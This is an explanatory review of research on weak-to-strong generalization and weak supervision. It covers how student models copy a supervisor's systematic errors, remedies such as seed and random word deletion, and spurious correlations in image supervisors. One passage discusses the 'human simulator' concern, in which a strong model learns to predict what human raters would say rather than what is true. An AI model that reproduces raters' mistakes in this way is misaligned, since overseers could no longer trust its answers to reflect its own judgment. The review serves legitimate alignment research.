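| Shortest | Those of the shortest inputs |
| Hardest for the student | Those on which a clean-label student is least confident |
| Easiest for the student | Those that a clean-label student gets right most confidently |

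Equally accurate labelers produced very different results, and training also progressed differently. Students trained on a small model's labels often generalized well at first, then began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Students learned the mistakes much sooner when the longest inputs were mislabeled. When labels were flipped at random, students often kept improving throughout training, because they learned the signal in the labels without modeling the errors.

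In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) offer an explanation for these differences. They argue that a student improves on its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. After random flips, a mislabeled review sits among similar reviews with correct labels, so a student that treats similar reviews alike can't fit the wrong label without getting the neighbors wrong. The longest reviews, however, all have wrong labels, so a student that attends to length can fit those mistakes without making errors elsewhere. Lang and colleagues explicitly include coarse logical rules among the teachers their theory covers. They show that developers can check the theory's conditions on finite data, and they find evidence that the conditions hold in practice. But the theory gives little reason to expect a student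 to improve on a pure keyword rule, since a language model can copy such a rule so easily.

The labeler that errs on hard inputs may be the most realistic, since people also tend to make mistakes on difficult questions. Burns and colleagues studied a related case in which the supervisor skips hard examples instead of mislabeling them. They fine-tuned models on the correct moves for easy chess puzzles only. The models did well on the average test puzzle, but on puzzles rated above 2000 in difficulty they did about as well as before fine-tuning or slightly worse, even though they had seen no wrong labels.

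### Mistakes on long inputs are not a length rule

In the longest-input experiment, the labeler gives the correct label to every short input and the opposite of the correct label to every long one. Length determines only whether a label is correct, so the experiment doesn't test whether students learn to label by length.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 film reviews, half are favorable, including half of the 200 longest. One labeler flips the labels of those 200. Another labels a collection in which favorable reviews tend to be longer. This labeler calls every review above a certain length positive and all others negative, which is correct 80% of the time.

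| | Flips the 200 longest | Labels by length |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 80% |
| Labels that sentiment alone predicts | 80% | 80% |
| Labels that length alone predicts | 50% | 100% |
| What a student needs to predict every label | Sentiment and length | Length |

A student of the first labeler has to work out the sentiment of every review and then reverse its answer if the review is long, because length by itself doesn't help predict the labels. A student of the second labeler can ignore sentiment.

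The two-feature linear student from the theory of weak-to-strong training can be given sentiment s, scored +1 or −1, and length L, scored +1 for the 200 longest reviews and −1 for the rest. The first labeler's output is −s × L. The best fit of the form a × s + b × L has a = 0.6 and b = 0, so the student ignores length and classifies every review correctly. It can't copy the labeler's mistakes because it can't multiply the two features. If the same student trains on the second labeler's output, with L now marking which side of that labeler's length cutoff a review falls on, it follows length alone.

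Fine-tuned language models can learn such combinations, and Burns and colleagues' students did so quickly. The experiment therefore shows that a student can quickly learn where its supervisor is wrong if a visible feature marks the errors. We might expect a plain length rule to be at least as easy to learn, since it requires less. But the experiment does not test whether a student would learn the cue instead of the concept, because the student needs the concept either way.

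### Writing the supervisor's answer into the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to imitate. They ended every prompt with the supervisor's verdict, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", and then trained the student on the same verdicts as labels. The student could fit every label by repeating one word of its prompt, without considering the question.

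The students' average PGR was only 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. A modified loss that encourages students to trust their own confident answers normally brought the PGR to about 0.8. Here the PGR reached only 0.046 ± 0.108 with that loss, although it helped on several tasks.

This is a real shortcut, and unlike in the length experiment, the cue competes with the concept. The cue predicts all of the labels and the student can read it directly, whereas most surface features of real text are less obvious and less reliable. A PGR of zero shows that the students' answers followed the sentence, but not that the students could no longer judge the questions. Testing them with the sentence removed, or with a verdict that the supervisor had not given, would show more about what they had learned.

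An experiment without fine-tuning suggests that a visible answer does not by itself cause the copying. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked language models to identify emotions or moral themes in short texts. Each prompt included 5 to 75 worked examples, the first of which was the text the model had to label, with a proposed label. The instructions were to do the task, not to copy the answer.

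The more capable models, including GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, usually repeated the label proposed in the prompt when it came from the dataset. When the researchers substituted a random label, these models repeated it much less often, and their answers were closer to the dataset's label, which they had not seen, than to the random one. Smaller and less capable models copied both kinds of label more often.

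The comparison with Burns and colleagues is loose because the two studies used different models and tasks. A random emotion label is often absurd, while a small model's wrong verdict on a science question may be plausible. But Chochlakis and colleagues' models had received no reward for copying the labels they were given, whereas every training step in Burns and colleagues' experiment rewarded it. A capable model may disregard a bad answer in its prompt and still learn to repeat such answers when fine-tuned on them.

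### Would a stronger model copy people's mistakes?

Burns and colleagues worry that human mistakes will be easier for future models to copy than a small model's mistakes are, a concern they call *imitation saliency*. The text models train on is full of people's misconceptions, habits and hasty judgments. A model could therefore have an accessible representation of what a typical person would say about an answer, as well as its own estimate of whether the answer is correct. If the labels record what people say, that representation will fit them better than the model's own estimate.

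Alignment researchers had already called this failure the "human simulator". Burns and colleagues suggest testing for it by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise a strong model, because the supervisors would still be less capable than the model but would make human mistakes.

Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from these experiments. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on an online forum, has an optimist and a pessimist argue over whether consistent mistakes by human raters would be disastrous or only slightly harmful. The optimist cites experiments with handwritten digits in which a network learned well from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label remained slightly more common than any wrong one. If the noise is spread evenly over ten digits, each digit gets two of the twenty noisy labels and the correct digit gets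 a third from the clean label, and this three-to-two lead is enough for the network to learn well.

In the comments, johnswentworth sided with the pessimists, objecting that such results depend on the correct label being the most common. When a wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50%. Another commenter replied that accuracy had begun to fall well before that point, so which label was most common could not fully explain the results.

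The way the student groups inputs determines whether the correct label is the most common one in a group. With the keyword rule, 400 of the 500 unfavorable film reviews have the correct label, so a student that sorts reviews only by sentiment can treat the other 100 as noise. But those 100 all contain "brilliant". If the student also notices the keyword, they form a separate group in which every label is wrong, so robustness to random noise doesn't protect the student there.

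The commenters also disagreed about Burns and colleagues' agreement figures. johnswentworth roughly estimated from the charts that the supervisor was right 60% of the time, and that the student agreed with 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. The student would then be wrong on 6% of all inputs where the supervisor is right (10% × 60%), and on 28% where it agrees with the supervisor's wrong answer (70% × 40%). On this estimate, copying accounts for most of the student's errors. Another commenter objected that some of the 28% would remain even with clean labels, because the two models find some of the same questions hard.

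A simpler calculation uses overall accuracy instead of dividing up the mistakes. In a talk about the paper, Burns and colleagues put the accuracy of a GPT-2-level supervisor at about 62% and that of GPT-4 trained on clean labels at about 90%. They typically recovered about half of such a gap, which would put the student at around 76%, 14 points above its supervisor but 14 points below what it would reach with clean labels. Some of that loss probably comes from random noise rather than copying. Still, the supervisor's errors substantially reduced the student's accuracy even in the setting that optimists cite.

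The optimists' best evidence is that a fixed supervisor's mistakes mattered less as students grew larger. One commenter skeptical of this trend's relevance thought the strongest counterevidence was in the paper's own appendix, where students overfitted badly to errors they could easily predict. Another argument in the same discussion was that developers could keep larger models from getting worse by stopping training at the right moment, though performance might then level off. The result depends on how quickly a model learns the task compared with how quickly it learns the supervisor's mistakes, and larger models could learn both faster.

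The trend with size is reassuring about mistakes that resemble a small model's. It provides little evidence about mistakes that can be predicted from a visible feature, and the appendix experiments suggest that students learn those readily. Human mistakes probably include some of each. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise is a poor stand-in for human error, despite the good results it produced.

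### Later experiments

Most follow-up work has used real small models as supervisors. The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with open models, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The student improved on its supervisor in all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI's Bayesian interpretation is that the labels fit the weak model's heuristics better than they fit the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth. Its experiments did not include labelers whose errors follow a simple rule, like those in Burns and colleagues' appendix, so they don't test how far the prior can overcome such errors.

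Goel and colleagues give indirect evidence about error structure. Before training, they measured how similar each supervisor's answers were to its student's. Across their 12 pairs of models, gains tended to be larger when the answers were less similar. A dissimilar supervisor's mistakes may be harder for the student to reproduce, but the student may also have more to learn from that supervisor. The correlation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

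*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that students also overfit significantly to weak supervisors' wrong answers in mathematics, based on experiments with three families of language models on two benchmarks. It also finds that discarding the wrong answers may leave a set of questions that is less useful for learning to solve hard problems.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) uses a setup closer to the artificial labelers. It fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, a collection of multi-step math word problems, using a fixed rule to produce wrong supervision for one subset of the problems and leaving the rest correct. During training, the loss fell and settled while the model's accuracy on the affected subset declined, so a developer who watched only the loss would have thought the run was successful.

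This setup resembles the longest-input labeler more than the keyword rule, since the supervision is correct on most problems and wrong on a chosen subset. The fall in accuracy is evidence of a learned rule only if it extends to problems outside the training set. The experimenters also tried a version that began with wrong labels, then repeatedly updated the supervision using the model's own final answers. Accuracy on the affected problems also fell in this version, even as the loss leveled off. Because the student's mistakes become part of its next round of labels, the supervisor's original errors can persist even after it stops providing labels.

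## Do models trained on keyword-matched labels learn the keywords?

The rule that sorts film reviews by the word "brilliant" is a simplified version of a common practice. In *programmatic weak supervision*, people write short programs to label data. Each program, called a *labeling function*, checks an example for a keyword or pattern, or looks something up in a database, and either outputs a label or abstains. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (Boecking, Neiswanger and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. A function that assigns posts containing "launch" to the space group would be right about 70% of the time.

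Several functions may vote on the same example and disagree. Developers can take a majority vote or use a *label model*, which estimates each function's accuracy from how the votes agree and conflict, usually without any clean labels. They then fine-tune a pretrained classifier on the combined labels. *Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining votes and found that majority voting was among the best. But if only one keyword function votes on a document, no method of combining votes can correct its mistake.

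Developers could use the labeling functions as the classifier, but they train a model because they hope for one that "generalizes beyond the labelers" (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022, *Language Models in the Loop*). They want it to label examples on which every function abstains and to correct some of the functions' mistakes, and a model that has learned only the keywords can do neither.

Language models can also supply the labeling functions. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompts code-generating models to write them. Smith and colleagues instead ask a language model questions about each example, such as whether a comment asks the reader to do something. Classifiers trained on their best model's answers scored 7.1 percentage points higher on average than those trained on the original coded rules. Part of the reason may be that a student can't reproduce the answer to such a question by checking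 for one word.

### One rule, two students

Lang and colleagues tested a rule much like the "brilliant" rule on IMDb film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves the review unlabeled. The rule labels only 6% of reviews. The researchers trained two linear classifiers on these labels. One uses only which words a review contains, and the other uses a SentenceBERT embedding, a list of numbers that a pretrained model produces to represent the whole text.

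| Test reviews | Accuracy of the rule | Word-based student | Embedding-based student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, rule votes (4%) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 95.5% |
| Positive, rule votes (2%) | 67.1% | 67.1% | 69.1% |
| Negative, rule abstains (46%) | – | 100% | 85.8% |
| Positive, rule abstains (48%) | – | 0% | 74.9% |
| All reviews | – | 50.1% | 81.8% |

The word-based student scored exactly the same as the rule on reviews where the rule votes, and it called every other review negative. The same kind of classifier reaches 84.9% when trained on clean labels, but here two words determined every label. The embedding-based student came fairly close to the 89.4% it reaches with clean labels, probably because its embeddings represent a review's tone more prominently than the presence of a single word.

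Even the embedding-based student barely improved on the rule for positive reviews that contain one of the two words. It gets 31% of these reviews wrong, but copying the rule can explain only part of that, because the student also gets 25% wrong among positive reviews on which the rule abstains. Roughly 70% of the rule's votes are negative, which may have biased the student toward negative answers in general.

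*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) suggests how a student can learn more than such a rule. Some examples contain both an easy pattern that the weak supervisor recognizes and a harder one that only the student can use. For instance, a review might call a film "incredible" and then praise the acting at length. The weak supervisor labels these examples using the easy pattern, and the student learns the harder pattern from the labels. In the paper's experiments, students did better as the share of such examples rose.

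### Equally noisy labels, different confidence

Lang and colleagues' students had fixed features, whereas Dong, Wang and Shang (2023), in *Debiasing Made State-of-the-art*, fine-tuned BERT. Their labels came from *seed matching*, one of the simplest forms of programmatic weak supervision. The user lists a few *seed words* for each class, and a document gets the class whose seed words appear in it most often. The three researchers used six datasets, two of which contain the same documents as two others but divide them into finer classes.

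| Dataset | Classes | Documents with a seed word | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, broad | 5 | 9,460 of 13,081 | 11.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups, broad | 5 | 7,671 of 17,871 | 12.5% |
| AG News | 4 | 32,359 of 120,000 | 16.3% |
| 20 Newsgroups, fine | 17 | 10,455 of 17,871 | 25.7% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 2 | 990 of 10,662 | 28.4% |
| New York Times, fine | 26 | 8,229 of 13,081 | 31.8% |

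The mistakes are easy to understand. A post complaining about pointless car options gets the label "computer" because it mentions power windows. A post about a circuit judge's order against abortion protesters gets the label "science" because of the word "circuit".

Mistakes in the seed-matched labels substantially reduce a classifier's performance. On the broad version of 20 Newsgroups, a classifier trained on all the seed-matched labels scored 80.1%. When Dong and colleagues used the true labels to discard the wrong ones, about 960 of 7,671, the score rose to 90.6%.

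A developer without true labels has to guess which labels to discard. The usual method is to train a classifier on all of them and keep the ones it gives the highest probability, called its confidence. This works if the classifier has learned sentiment, because it will then have low confidence in the 200 labels that the "brilliant" rule gets wrong. If it has learned the keyword instead, it will be equally confident in all 1,000 labels, and whichever half the developer keeps will still be about 20% wrong.

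To test whether the amount of noise or its pattern was the problem, Dong and colleagues built a control by randomly flipping some of the true labels on the same documents. The control had the same overall error rate as the seed-matched labels, the same error rate in each class, and the same rate at which each class was mistaken for each of the others. When a classifier was trained on the control, its most confident labels were mostly correct. The classifier trained on seed-matched labels made more errors among its most confident labels, so its confidence was a much poorer guide to which labels were correct.

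The two sets of labels differ only in which documents are mislabeled, so the difference in results comes from the pattern of errors. Memorization can't explain it, because the classifier had just as many wrong labels to memorize in the control. The documents that seed matching mislabels are conflict examples, where the seed words point to the wrong class, so BERT's high confidence in those labels is good evidence that it had learned to rely on the seed words.

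### Deleting the seed words

The simplest remedy for a classifier's reliance on seed words is *seed deletion*. Dong and colleagues delete the seed words of the assigned class from each document, keep the label, and train a classifier on the remaining text. The post about cars still has the label "computer" after the word "windows" is deleted, but little else in it resembles the other posts with that label, so the classifier is likely to give the label a low probability. Deleting the seed words therefore makes the rule's systematic errors look more like random ones.

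They keep the half of the labels that this classifier is most confident in and train a new classifier on them. The new classifier then labels more documents over five rounds of self-training.

Seed deletion requires a list of the seed words, which may be private or lost. *Random deletion* doesn't need the list, because it randomly removes a large share p of the words in each document. It relies on a document usually having one or two seed words but many other words that indicate its topic.

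Suppose a document has n_s seed words and n_c other words that indicate its true class, and each word is deleted independently with probability p. The chance that all the seed words disappear is p^(n_s). The chance that all the other indicative words disappear is p^(n_c), so at least one survives with probability 1 − p^(n_c). Deletion has the intended effect when both things happen, which has probability

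r = p^(n_s) × (1 − p^(n_c)).

Setting the derivative of r with respect to p to zero gives p^(n_c) = n_s / (n_s + n_c), so the best deletion ratio is

p* = (n_s / (n_s + n_c))^(1/n_c).

For AG News, Dong and colleagues assume one seed word and estimate 27 indicative words in a typical document. The best deletion ratio is (1/28)^(1/27), or about 0.88, which gives r = 0.88 × (1 − 1/28), or about 0.85. At that ratio, about three of the 27 indicative words survive on average. Deleting half the words would give r = 0.50, because the seed word would survive half the time. Deleting 99% would give r = 0.24, because usually no indicative words would be left.

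The method is more reliable on longer documents. For 20 Newsgroups, with an estimated 140 indicative words per document, the best ratio is 0.97 and r is 0.96. For Rotten Tomatoes, with 13 indicative words per review, r reaches only 0.76.

These estimates are generous because they count every word as indicative except stop words (such as "the" and "of") and punctuation. If only five words in an AG News article indicated its topic, r would fall to 0.41 at a ratio of 0.88, and the best ratio would raise it only to 0.58. In the experiments, though, performance peaked at high ratios, around 0.9 or above, and at somewhat lower ratios for the datasets with short documents, as the formula predicts.

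Both forms of deletion worked well. The scores below are micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each document has one label.

| Dataset | Seed deletion | Random deletion | Only the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 84.3 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups, broad | 86.4 | 84.4 | 90.6 |
| New York Times, broad | 92.4 | 91.7 | 97.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, fine | 73.7 | 76.3 | 81.1 |
| New York Times, fine | 81.7 | 84.6 | 96.5 |

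On the broad version of 20 Newsgroups, seed deletion closed 60% of the gap between training on all the labels and training on only the correct ones. The largest improvement over ordinary confidence-based selection was about 40 points, on the fine version of the New York Times data. Random deletion still left a gap of 12 points on that dataset.

Random deletion sometimes beats seed deletion, so it must do more than remove seed words. It also regularizes the model by training it on varied fragments of text, which helps against many kinds of overfitting. Dong and colleagues tested these two effects separately on 20 Newsgroups. When they deleted words at random but always kept the seed words, performance was significantly worse than with ordinary random deletion, even though the texts differed by only a word or two. When they removed the seed words first, further random deletion helped only slightly.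 Random deletion also beat early stopping, whichever epoch they chose. This fits the linear theory, in which early stopping offers little protection against a prominent cue.

*Policy agendas of the American state legislatures*, a political science paper, uses a similar remedy. It assigns bills to topics, starting from a dictionary of keywords, and warns that a model trained directly on the dictionary's labels "could perfectly reverse-engineer the dictionary method". To prevent this, it corrupts the training text in several ways, including replacing random words with synonyms, so that the model has to learn from the context around the keywords.

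### Cues that deletion leaves in place

Deletion works because a keyword occupies one or two positions in a text. Suppose instead that a rule labels long reviews positive and short ones negative. Deleting 88% of the words shortens a 400-word review to 48 words and a 100-word review to 12. The first is still four times as long as the second, so a student can predict every label as easily as before by using a lower cutoff.

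The formula shows the same problem for any cue spread over many words, such as a confident tone. If 20 words carry the cue and 27 carry the concept, all 20 have to disappear, which happens less than 9% of the time at a ratio of 0.88. Even at the best ratio, 0.97, r is only 0.31.

A developer who knows that length is the cue can cut every text to the same number of words. But random deletion was attractive because it works on unknown cues, and it loses that advantage when the cue is length. This limitation matters in practice because some labeling functions for preference data compare the lengths of two replies.

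Dong and colleagues found that random deletion brought no significant improvement on labels from X-Class, a method that compares a document's embedding with embeddings of the class names. They suggest this is because X-Class doesn't match particular words, so its errors don't depend on a few words that deletion could remove.

### Do stronger models outperform the rules?

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of pretraining directly by comparing versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, pretrained on different amounts of text. They fine-tuned each version on rule-based labels and tracked how well it matched those labels and the clean ones. Versions pretrained on 1 million or 10 million words fitted the rules' labels faster than the clean labels and struggled to outperform the rules at any point. The standard version, pretrained on about 100 billion words,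 at first matched the clean labels better than the rules' labels, but moved toward the rules with further training. Burns and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy when they used small models as supervisors.

A developer therefore has to stop training at the right moment, and Zhu and colleagues criticize earlier reports of success on this point. They reran five training methods on eight datasets. All five outperformed the rules when the researchers used clean validation labels to choose the training settings and when to stop. Three of the methods can run without clean labels, but these barely outperformed the rules when the validation labels also came from the rules. Choosing settings with those labels worked no better than choosing them at random, probably because it favors models that imitate the rules.

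The clean labels were also more useful for training than for validation. On most of the text-classification tasks, fine-tuning on about ten clean examples per class matched or beat one of the best methods, which had used the same examples only for validation. Zhu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the rules' labels and then on a few clean examples. This worked much less well when the clean label matched the rule's label on more than 70% of those examples. Much of the correction therefore came from examples where the two labels disagreed, as we would expect if the first stage had taught the model the rules.

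Lang and colleagues' embedding-based student did improve on the rule that labeled its training data, without clean labels for early stopping. This may be because it was a linear classifier on fixed embeddings and couldn't fit the rule exactly, whereas a fully fine-tuned RoBERTa can.

Zhang and colleagues replied that the older benchmarks were too easy. They confirmed that on four of six, fewer than 200 clean labels were enough to match a model that had also used the rules' labels. But it took more than 1,000 on Banking77, where the task is to sort bank customers' queries into 77 types and the rules are 209 keyword functions. Better rules also made the rules' labels more useful. When they rewrote the functions for ChemProt, a task about relations between chemicals and proteins, the accuracy of the votes rose from 55% to 63%, and the number of clean labels needed to match the rule-trained model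 doubled from about 800 to 1,600.

Zhang and colleagues gave the weakly trained models clean labels too, first for early stopping and then for further fine-tuning. Their comparison shows that rule-based labels can be a valuable starting point for hard tasks, but not that a student trained on those labels alone avoids relying on the keywords. Their classifiers were also all BERT-type models, which are far smaller than current language models.

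Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a larger student, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in *Enhancing Disease Detection in Radiology Reports Through Fine-tuning Lightweight LLM*. NegBio, a rule-based tool, labeled chest X-ray reports for 13 findings, and two human annotators labeled 100 reports for the test. Precision is the share of the model's findings that are correct, recall is the share of true findings that the model identifies, and F1 combines the two.

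| Labeler | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama after 3,000 NegBio-labeled reports | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Llama after 4,500 NegBio-labeled reports | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| NegBio | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The student outperformed NegBio, then lost most of its lead with more data. Its precision rose and its recall fell, both toward NegBio's values, so it seems to have been learning NegBio's tendency to miss findings. Wei and colleagues also describe this as overfitting to NegBio's labels.

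The gain itself is less certain. A lead of 0.04 on 100 reports is small, and Wei and colleagues used those same reports to choose the amount of training, a practice that Zhu and colleagues criticize. The training data also included twice as many reports that GPT-4o had labeled for a related task, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-4o. When prompted directly, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.86, well above both the student and the rules, so a developer with access to such a model may have little reason to use the rules' labels.

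Accuracy doesn't directly show how much a classifier relies on its labeling functions. Researchers have developed a score that measures this reliance, XPASC, and a training method that discourages it, KnowMAN. Torri, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic identification of diagnosis from hospital discharge letters*, used a simpler check. They grouped the diagnosis entries in Italian hospital letters, used keywords to decide which groups meant bronchiolitis, and trained a classifier on the resulting labels. Then they tested it on the letters with and without the diagnosis entries. The results differed little, which they take as a sign that the classifier had learned from the whole letter. The check is a good one, but a letter may also name the disease outside the diagnosis entry, where a classifier that had learned only the word "bronchiolitis" could still find it.

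## What if the supervisor learned a spurious correlation from its own training data?

A keyword function relies on keywords because someone wrote it that way. A small model can learn a similar bias from correctly labeled data that contains few conflict examples. If nearly all the cows in its training photographs stand in pastures and nearly all the camels in deserts, the model may mislabel a cow in a desert. It will then pass some of its mistakes on to the student.

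Liu and colleagues studied this problem in theory and in image experiments. They call the typical photographs the *majority group* and the atypical ones, such as cows in deserts, the *minority group*. If the supervisor labels photographs by their background, the minority group consists of conflict examples.

The paper's results depend on the minority group's share of two datasets. Its share of the labeled data that trained the supervisor is s (η_ℓ in the paper), and its share of the unlabeled examples that the supervisor then labels for the student is u (η_u). The two shares differ if, for example, a supervisor trained on farm photographs labels photographs from a zoo. A developer who starts with an existing supervisor can't change s but can often choose u.

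### A supervisor that is less precise on unusual examples

The theory concerns regression, where models predict a number instead of a category. The correct label is a weighted sum of *core features* plus random noise. In the example, the core features describe the animal, and separate *group features* indicate whether the background is typical for that animal. The group features have no effect on the correct label.

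The supervisor's representation entangles core and group features by including each core feature both alone and multiplied by each group feature. For example, it might have one feature for horns and another for horns against an unusual background. The correct rule gives the multiplied features a weight of zero, but the supervisor estimates every weight from a limited number of noisy labels, so it gives them small weights by accident. These errors matter most on kinds of examples that were rare in its training data.

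The student partly separates the animal from the background. It has the same core features as the supervisor and needs at most as many group features. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong model may have learned the animals' natural habitats in pretraining, which lets it represent a typical background more simply than a weaker model could. Both models can represent the correct rule exactly, so the student's advantage is that it uses data more efficiently.

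The mathematics is simplest if the student's group features have nothing in common with the supervisor's. The student then can't reproduce mistakes that vary with the background, so it averages them over the pool. A fitted line is most accurate near the center of the data used to fit it, and for the same reason this average is most accurate when the pool has the same mix of groups as the supervisor's training data. With a large pool, the average squared errors are

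supervisor error = c × [p + (t − s)² × D]

student error = c × [1 + (u − s)² × D].

Here t is the minority share in the test data, and p is the number of versions of each core feature in the supervisor's representation, counting the plain one. D is the squared distance between the two groups in that representation, relative to the spread within each group. c is the variance of the label noise times the number of core features, divided by the number of examples the supervisor was trained on.

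If the two shares match, the last term of the student's error disappears. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with enough supervisor-labeled data, the student then always improves on its supervisor. If the shares differ, this improvement shrinks with the square of the difference. It is also smaller when the student and supervisor represent the groups in similar ways.

The table shows four cases with p = 2, D = 10, c = 1 and a balanced test set (t = 0.5).

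| Minority share in the supervisor's training data (s) | Minority share in the pool (u) | Supervisor error | Student error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −0.6 |

In the first row, the supervisor's skewed training data does not increase the student's error. Balancing the pool, the usual advice for imbalanced data, here raises that error from 1.0 to 2.6. In the last row, a skewed pool makes the student worse than its balanced supervisor. Liu and colleagues give a similar example with shares of 0.4 and 0.1, in which the student does worse than its supervisor whenever D exceeds 12.5 × (p − 1).

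These two failures depend on a step in the proof that treats the group features in each dataset as one cluster whose center moves with the minority share. That doesn't fit the setup, where the two groups form two clusters. For a supervisor with s = 0.5, the formula gives an extra error of 0.25D on the majority group, 0.25D on the minority group, and zero on an even mix of the two. But the error on an even mix must be the average of the errors on the two groups, which is 0.25D.

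With two clusters, the gain can be worked out for the simplest case, in which p = 2 and the student can't tell the groups apart:

gain = c × [1 + D × ((s² + (1 − s)²)/2 − (u − s)²)] / [1 + s(1 − s)D].

The gains in the table become 2.7, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.5. They still shrink with the squared difference between the shares. But as long as neither share exceeds one half, the student in this simple case never does worse than its supervisor on a balanced test. It can still do worse on the majority group alone, as in the second row. Liu and colleagues' simulations match their own formula, as we would expect if the simulated group features formed a single cluster.

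### Testing the prediction on four image datasets

The experiments therefore matter more than the exact formula. Liu and colleagues paired five pretrained image models (ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE) in all ten combinations. In each pair, the model less accurate on the task supervised the other. They kept the pretrained features fixed and trained only the final classification layer.

They built one dataset, BG-COCO, themselves by placing cats and dogs in indoor and outdoor scenes. The other three already existed.

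| Dataset | Task | Cue | Minority share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old face | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine types of object | Background | 0% |

All test sets were balanced. Besides average accuracy, Liu and colleagues measured *worst-group accuracy*, the model's lowest accuracy on any one group. A group is a combination of label and cue, such as landbirds on water. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

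They first trained supervisors on balanced data and increased the minority share of the pool from zero. Then they trained supervisors on data with the original, skewed minority share and increased the pool's share from that level to one half. The theory predicts that the student's gain over its supervisor rises in the first experiment and falls in the second. The table shows how many of the ten pairs behaved as predicted.

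| Dataset | Balanced supervisor: average gain rose | Balanced supervisor: worst-group gain rose | Skewed supervisor: average gain fell | Skewed supervisor: worst-group gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| BFFHQ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| BG-COCO | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| ImageNet-9 | 7 | – | 9 | – |

For average accuracy, the prediction held in 36 of 40 cases with balanced supervisors and in 32 of 40 with skewed ones. For worst-group accuracy, it held in 29 of 30 cases with balanced supervisors and in 22 of 30 with skewed ones.

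Each supervisor stays the same while the pool changes, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. The more surprising result is that adding minority examples to the pool usually made the students of skewed supervisors worse, even on the worst group. These supervisors are least reliable on minority examples, so a balanced pool contains more wrong labels.

When the pool was as skewed as the supervisor's training data, students improved on their supervisors on all four datasets, averaged over the ten pairs. This includes ImageNet-9, where neither the supervisor's training data nor the pool contained any objects on mismatched backgrounds.

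Balanced data isn't always best, even when every label is correct. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of a list of integers is odd or even. The spurious cue was whether the largest integer is odd or even. When the cue matched the label in half of the training examples, none of the two-layer models reached 100% on a test where the cue was misleading. When it matched in 90% of them, 77% of the models did. One-layer models did not benefit, and imbalance kept them relying on the cue. The task is artificial and involved no weak supervisor, but here too the effect of imbalance depended on the model.

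### Retraining on the examples the student is sure of

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched shares that needs no group labels. After the student has trained on the supervisor's labels, they keep the part of the pool on which it is most confident. They then retrain it on the supervisor's labels for those examples, using the *generalized cross-entropy* loss:

loss = (1 − P^q) / q.

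P is the probability the student gives the supervisor's label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy, −ln P, which grows without limit as P approaches 0. For larger q, the loss can't exceed 1/q.

Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each example's influence on training by P^q. If q is 0.7, a label to which the student assigns 90% probability keeps 93% of its influence, while a label assigned 1% keeps only 4%. Labels with very low probability under the student therefore have little effect on its training.

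The table shows the average improvement over ordinary training on the supervisor's labels. The percentages are relative, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 63% counts as 5%.

| Dataset | Balanced supervisor, skewed pool: average | Balanced supervisor, skewed pool: worst group | Skewed supervisor, balanced pool: average | Skewed supervisor, balanced pool: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 6.3% | 10.1% | 7.7% | 32.2% |
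| BFFHQ | 5.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.6% |
| BG-COCO | 10.5% | 11.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | 12.2% | – | 11.2% | – |

Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 combinations of models, dataset and setting. All three declines occurred with a skewed supervisor, in pairs that included MAE.

Liu and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time to see which mattered. On Waterbirds with a skewed supervisor and a balanced pool, using the whole pool instead of the confident examples lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points. Returning to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4 points. With a balanced supervisor and a skewed pool, the two parts mattered about equally across the datasets.

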